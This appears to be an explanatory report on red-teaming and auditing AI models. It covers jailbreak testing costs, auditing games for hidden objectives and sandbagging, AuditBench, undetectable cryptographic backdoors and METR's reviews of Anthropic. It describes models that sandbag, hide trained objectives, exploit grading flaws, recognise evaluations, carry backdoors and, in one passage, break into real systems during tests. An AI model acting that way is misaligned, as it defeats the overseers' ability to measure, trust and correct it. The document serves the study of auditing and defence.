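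The evidence for layered safeguards is stronger, though indirect. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for Astra. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Sol in 1,500 trials against the public service, which suggests that the other layers stopped much of what the model would have answered. The two sets of tests differ, so they can't show how much each layer contributed. Cunningham and colleagues also found signs that their low-compute internal check and separate classifier catch different things, as independent layers should.

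Privileged access gives honest testers an advantage over attackers. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to unreleased safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off individual safeguards and account enforcement during the tests. In the three-layer example, a tester who can test each layer separately needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in total, instead of a million.

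No controlled comparison shows how much time such access saves. Such access may also mean that an outside attacker would need more hours than UK AISI did. Testers also need to keep their access until the developer has fixed the problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for that model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the testers from checking whether the update worked.

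### What a failed attack is worth

A red team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. After 1,000 random trials without a success, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations work. Timm and colleagues drew their trials from over 100 million combinations, so 300,000 working jailbreaks could remain. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that researchers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood every trial in July.

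FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accepts this point and calls a good result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It claims that failed attacks put a minimum price on success by a given method. The $14,000 figure means that someone using the same toolkit at random would probably have to spend at least that much to succeed, though a better method might cost less.

Making attacks harder can be useful even if every safeguard eventually fails. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Fable 5 withstood more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing before launch, and that Anthropic still thought complete prevention was probably impossible. The company aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone could use them widely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, someone who needs 300 attempts has only about a 5% chance of finishing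 undetected. The drawback of this monitoring is that Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

The same figures give a very rough estimate of the cost ratio. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is $700,000, or 50 times the $14,000 minimum for an attacker. The true ratio could be lower, because $14,000 is only a minimum for that toolkit. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out staff, classifiers and wrongful refusals, and because an attacker with a better method might spend less. But one search can protect against many attackers. If 1,000 people would otherwise each have spent $14,000 on a successful attack, the search cost OpenAI $700 per attacker.

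## Audits: the cost of finding what a developer or model conceals

In red-teaming, developers and testers usually both want to find a model's problems. An audit also has to work when the auditor is the only honest party, either because the developer would rather nobody found those problems or because the model behaves differently during testing.

### Why the auditor starts behind

Suppose a developer trains a model to give harmful advice in one of 10,000 kinds of situation and hides this from an auditor. The developer only has to choose the situation, but the auditor has to search for it at random, like a debater who can't tell which step of an argument is wrong.

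The developer also chooses what to disclose. If it runs twenty tests and publishes only the ten best results, it misleads the public at no extra cost. An auditor who can't see the records may have to repeat the tests to learn the other ten results.

Testing can also change what a model does. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model recognised 90% of an auditor's tests and always behaved well in those, only 100 of every 1,000 tests would be informative, and the auditor wouldn't know which ones.

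### Planting a secret for others to find

Researchers use auditing games to estimate auditors' chances of success. One team gives a model a hidden property, and other teams try to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training graded answers, and the researchers had also trained it not to admit this. Four teams had three days to investigate, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

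The three successful teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. This suggests that access matters, but because only one team lacked it, the difference could also be due to skill or luck.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors the harder task of detecting models that sandbag, or perform worse on a test than they could. Sandbagging may lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. At the UK AI Security Institute, a team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. An auditing team of about the same size had to identify those two without flagging the other three.

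The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate after 160 hours | Estimate after 240 hours |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
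| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were right about only one model, and Cedar, the one model they would have released, was sandbagging on many tests. After the second phase, they were right about two. Tossing a coin for each model would get at least two right 81% of the time.

More time would probably have helped the auditors. Their best technique was to train a model on a correct answer and see whether its scores jumped, but they ran out of time before trying this on every model and test. Taylor and colleagues later found that the technique would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew, for a score of four out of five. They caution that success in hindsight is weak evidence that the auditors could have won.

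The auditors spent 48 hours per model, or $4,800 at $100 an hour, not counting the time they took to prepare their methods. The rules did not cap the other team's hours, so the game doesn't provide a ratio of the two teams' costs. The game also involved only one auditing team, and the researchers had trained the models directly to underperform. Sandbagging that arises by accident, or from a model's own reasoning, could be easier or harder to find.

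Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof. But training on answers from other kinds of test did not reliably work, so the auditor has to know which dangerous ability to look for and already have a correct example of it.

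### Automated auditors

People who have learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues prepared 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

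The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful additional tool, which had a second AI model write many varied prompts for the target, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

How the researchers trained the target model mattered as much as the auditor's tools. Averaged across the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

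AuditBench also allows a rough comparison of the effort needed to hide a behaviour and to find it. One way of planting a behaviour used 40,000 generated documents. If these averaged 500 tokens, they contained 20 million tokens, not counting any training to stop the model confessing. One model trained this way was biased against AI regulation, and the agent with ordinary chat access found the bias in one of 16 attempts. At that rate, it would need 36 attempts, or 900,000 tokens, for a 90% chance of finding the bias at least once. That is about 5% of the tokens in the documents. With the best tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, so one attempt would usually be enough.

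This estimate is too favourable to the auditor. It leaves out the text that the tools and the target model produced. The 36 attempts would also yield 360 guesses, and in the benchmark a program that knew the answer picked out the right one. Although Sheshadri and colleagues consider checking a guess easier than thinking of the right one, a real auditor would still have to check them. The agents also knew that every model was hiding something, so they never had to clear an innocent model. The auditors in the sandbagging game made most of their mistakes on innocent models.

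Some agents failed because they used their tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler tools, the agents never tried it. Other agents had good evidence and misread it. One model's hidden behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents that had summaries describing exactly this mistook it for flattery. A more capable agent might avoid such mistakes, so the benchmark doesn't show the best that automated auditors can do.

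### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

A better auditor might have won any of these games, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no auditor could. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone with secret knowledge control a model's output. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. If the company plants a backdoor, anyone with the secret key can get an application approved by making small changes to it.

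One of the paper's two main results covers auditors who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, and it applies to any machine-learning model. It assumes that there are digital signatures nobody can forge efficiently. An auditor who found an input that triggered the backdoor would in effect have forged such a signature.

The other result covers auditors who can see everything, including the finished model and the random numbers used to train it. For certain simple training methods, and under further cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an ordinary one trained the same way on the same data.

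The ratio of the auditor's work to the company's then has no upper limit. A longer key adds a little work for the company that plants the backdoor but multiplies the work of finding it. If a signature takes 2¹²⁸ steps to forge, an auditor who performs a billion steps a second needs about 10²² years. Neither access to the weights nor a larger budget makes the search practical.

The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, but not how common they are. It concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and a developer skilled enough to build the backdoor deliberately. It doesn't cover every way of planting one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes the theorem's backdoors from those that attackers create by tampering with training data. The hidden behaviours in AuditBench also came from ordinary training, and agents found many of them.

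### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes stop a backdoor from working without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the user can work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs, instead of relying on its answer to the suspicious one.

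Suppose the right answer is always three times the input. The model is correct almost everywhere, but a backdoor makes it return 0 for the input 1,234. The user picks a random number, say 5,000, and asks the model about 5,000 and 6,234. It returns 15,000 and 18,702. The difference is 3,702, which is the right answer for 1,234.

If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two answers has about a 1% chance of being wrong, so the calculation fails at most about 2% of the time. The user can repeat it with new random numbers and take the most common result. Five repetitions take ten queries no matter how well the developer has hidden the backdoor, and they don't require access to the weights.

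This works only if the true answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and the model is right on most inputs. A dishonest developer cannot remove the pattern by training the model, because the pattern comes from the question. But nobody knows of such a pattern for questions like whether a program is safe or legal advice is sound. Chen and colleagues faced the same obstacle when they tried to replace debate with random checks of human judgement.

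### METR's review of Anthropic

Nobody knows the right answer in a real audit, so it is much harder to tell how well the auditors did. The best-documented recent case involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting on aims their developers did not intend, which is called misalignment.

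The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or to stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments but kept its own conclusions.

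Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk. The conclusion may therefore not hold for more capable models.

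The unpublished examples also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report could not have found this out, however long they studied it.

### What closer access adds

METR had much less to work with in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. It had ordinary API access and a little extra information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. To find one with tests alone, it would have needed more tasks that were too hard for the model. This kind of audit becomes more expensive as models improve, because the auditor has to keep building harder tests.

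On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools.

On 5 November, METR published the results of a separate high-access assessment, for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The June tests could not have supported such a specific disagreement, although the two audits addressed different questions.

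Some problems appear only in a developer's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

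The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Six auditors each reading one flagged transcript a minute would have needed almost 13 years of full-time work. Automated review makes such a search practical, but here a Claude model was judging the behaviour of other Claude models, so it could have missed problems that Claude models tend to overlook.

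Having to share records with an outsider also helped in this case. Preparing the material exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search, so the company found the fourth incident before METR had to look for it.

The evidence on access to a model's internals is more mixed. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by more than three points on the group trained more strongly against confessing. The best tools needed only control over how prompts reached the model, which is still more access than an ordinary chat user has. In the sandbagging game, the most valuable form of access was permission to train the models. A developer could allow this on its own computers without handing over the weights.

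### Why developers limit what the public sees

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing resources and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can see more of this material and publish their conclusions.

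METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is serious if faster progress makes AI more dangerous, but a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers could not tell the difference. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

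Earlier in the year, redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

METR has some protection against selective disclosure. It is allowed to reveal that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depend on them, and in November it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This takes very little effort and shows readers where information is missing, but not what that information is.

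Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra points out that if they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Publishing the evidence also spreads the work of checking, because scientists outside the company can look for mistakes. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will make full openness impossible.

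### Who has to prove what

If an auditor has to prove that a model is dangerous, every problem they miss counts in the developer's favour. Making the developer prove that the model is safe lets the auditor reject a weak argument without finding the problem. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, setting out the company's case that the sabotage risk was very low. Anthropic published the report with one internal review and one by METR.

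This can greatly reduce the auditor's work. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". These flaws were visible in the argument and its supporting material, so METR did not have to catch the model doing anything dangerous.

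METR concluded that the report did not establish its claim, and said it would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. Based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, METR still accepted that the risk was very low. Anthropic therefore lost some credibility by making a weak case, but this did not change METR's conclusion about the risk.

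Developers can also answer specific questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that it gave OpenAI during its evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. But a false answer takes little effort to write, so a checklist works best when auditors can inspect a random sample of the records behind it and lying carries a penalty.

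A strict burden of proof can also block safe models, just as a debate judge who distrusts every long argument rejects true ones. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A developer may therefore be unable to prove that a safe model is safe, and withholding the model until there is proof would amount to a halt. Whether a halt is justified depends on how dangerous the other models are.

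### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is nevertheless too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

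Independent funding would remove one source of pressure, but it wouldn't give the auditor access or more authority. None of these games and reviews compared auditors with different funders, so they can't show how much the source of funding affects what auditors find. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some sign of independence. But Anthropic could have blocked the October review, so its publication doesn't show whether a harsher review would have been published.
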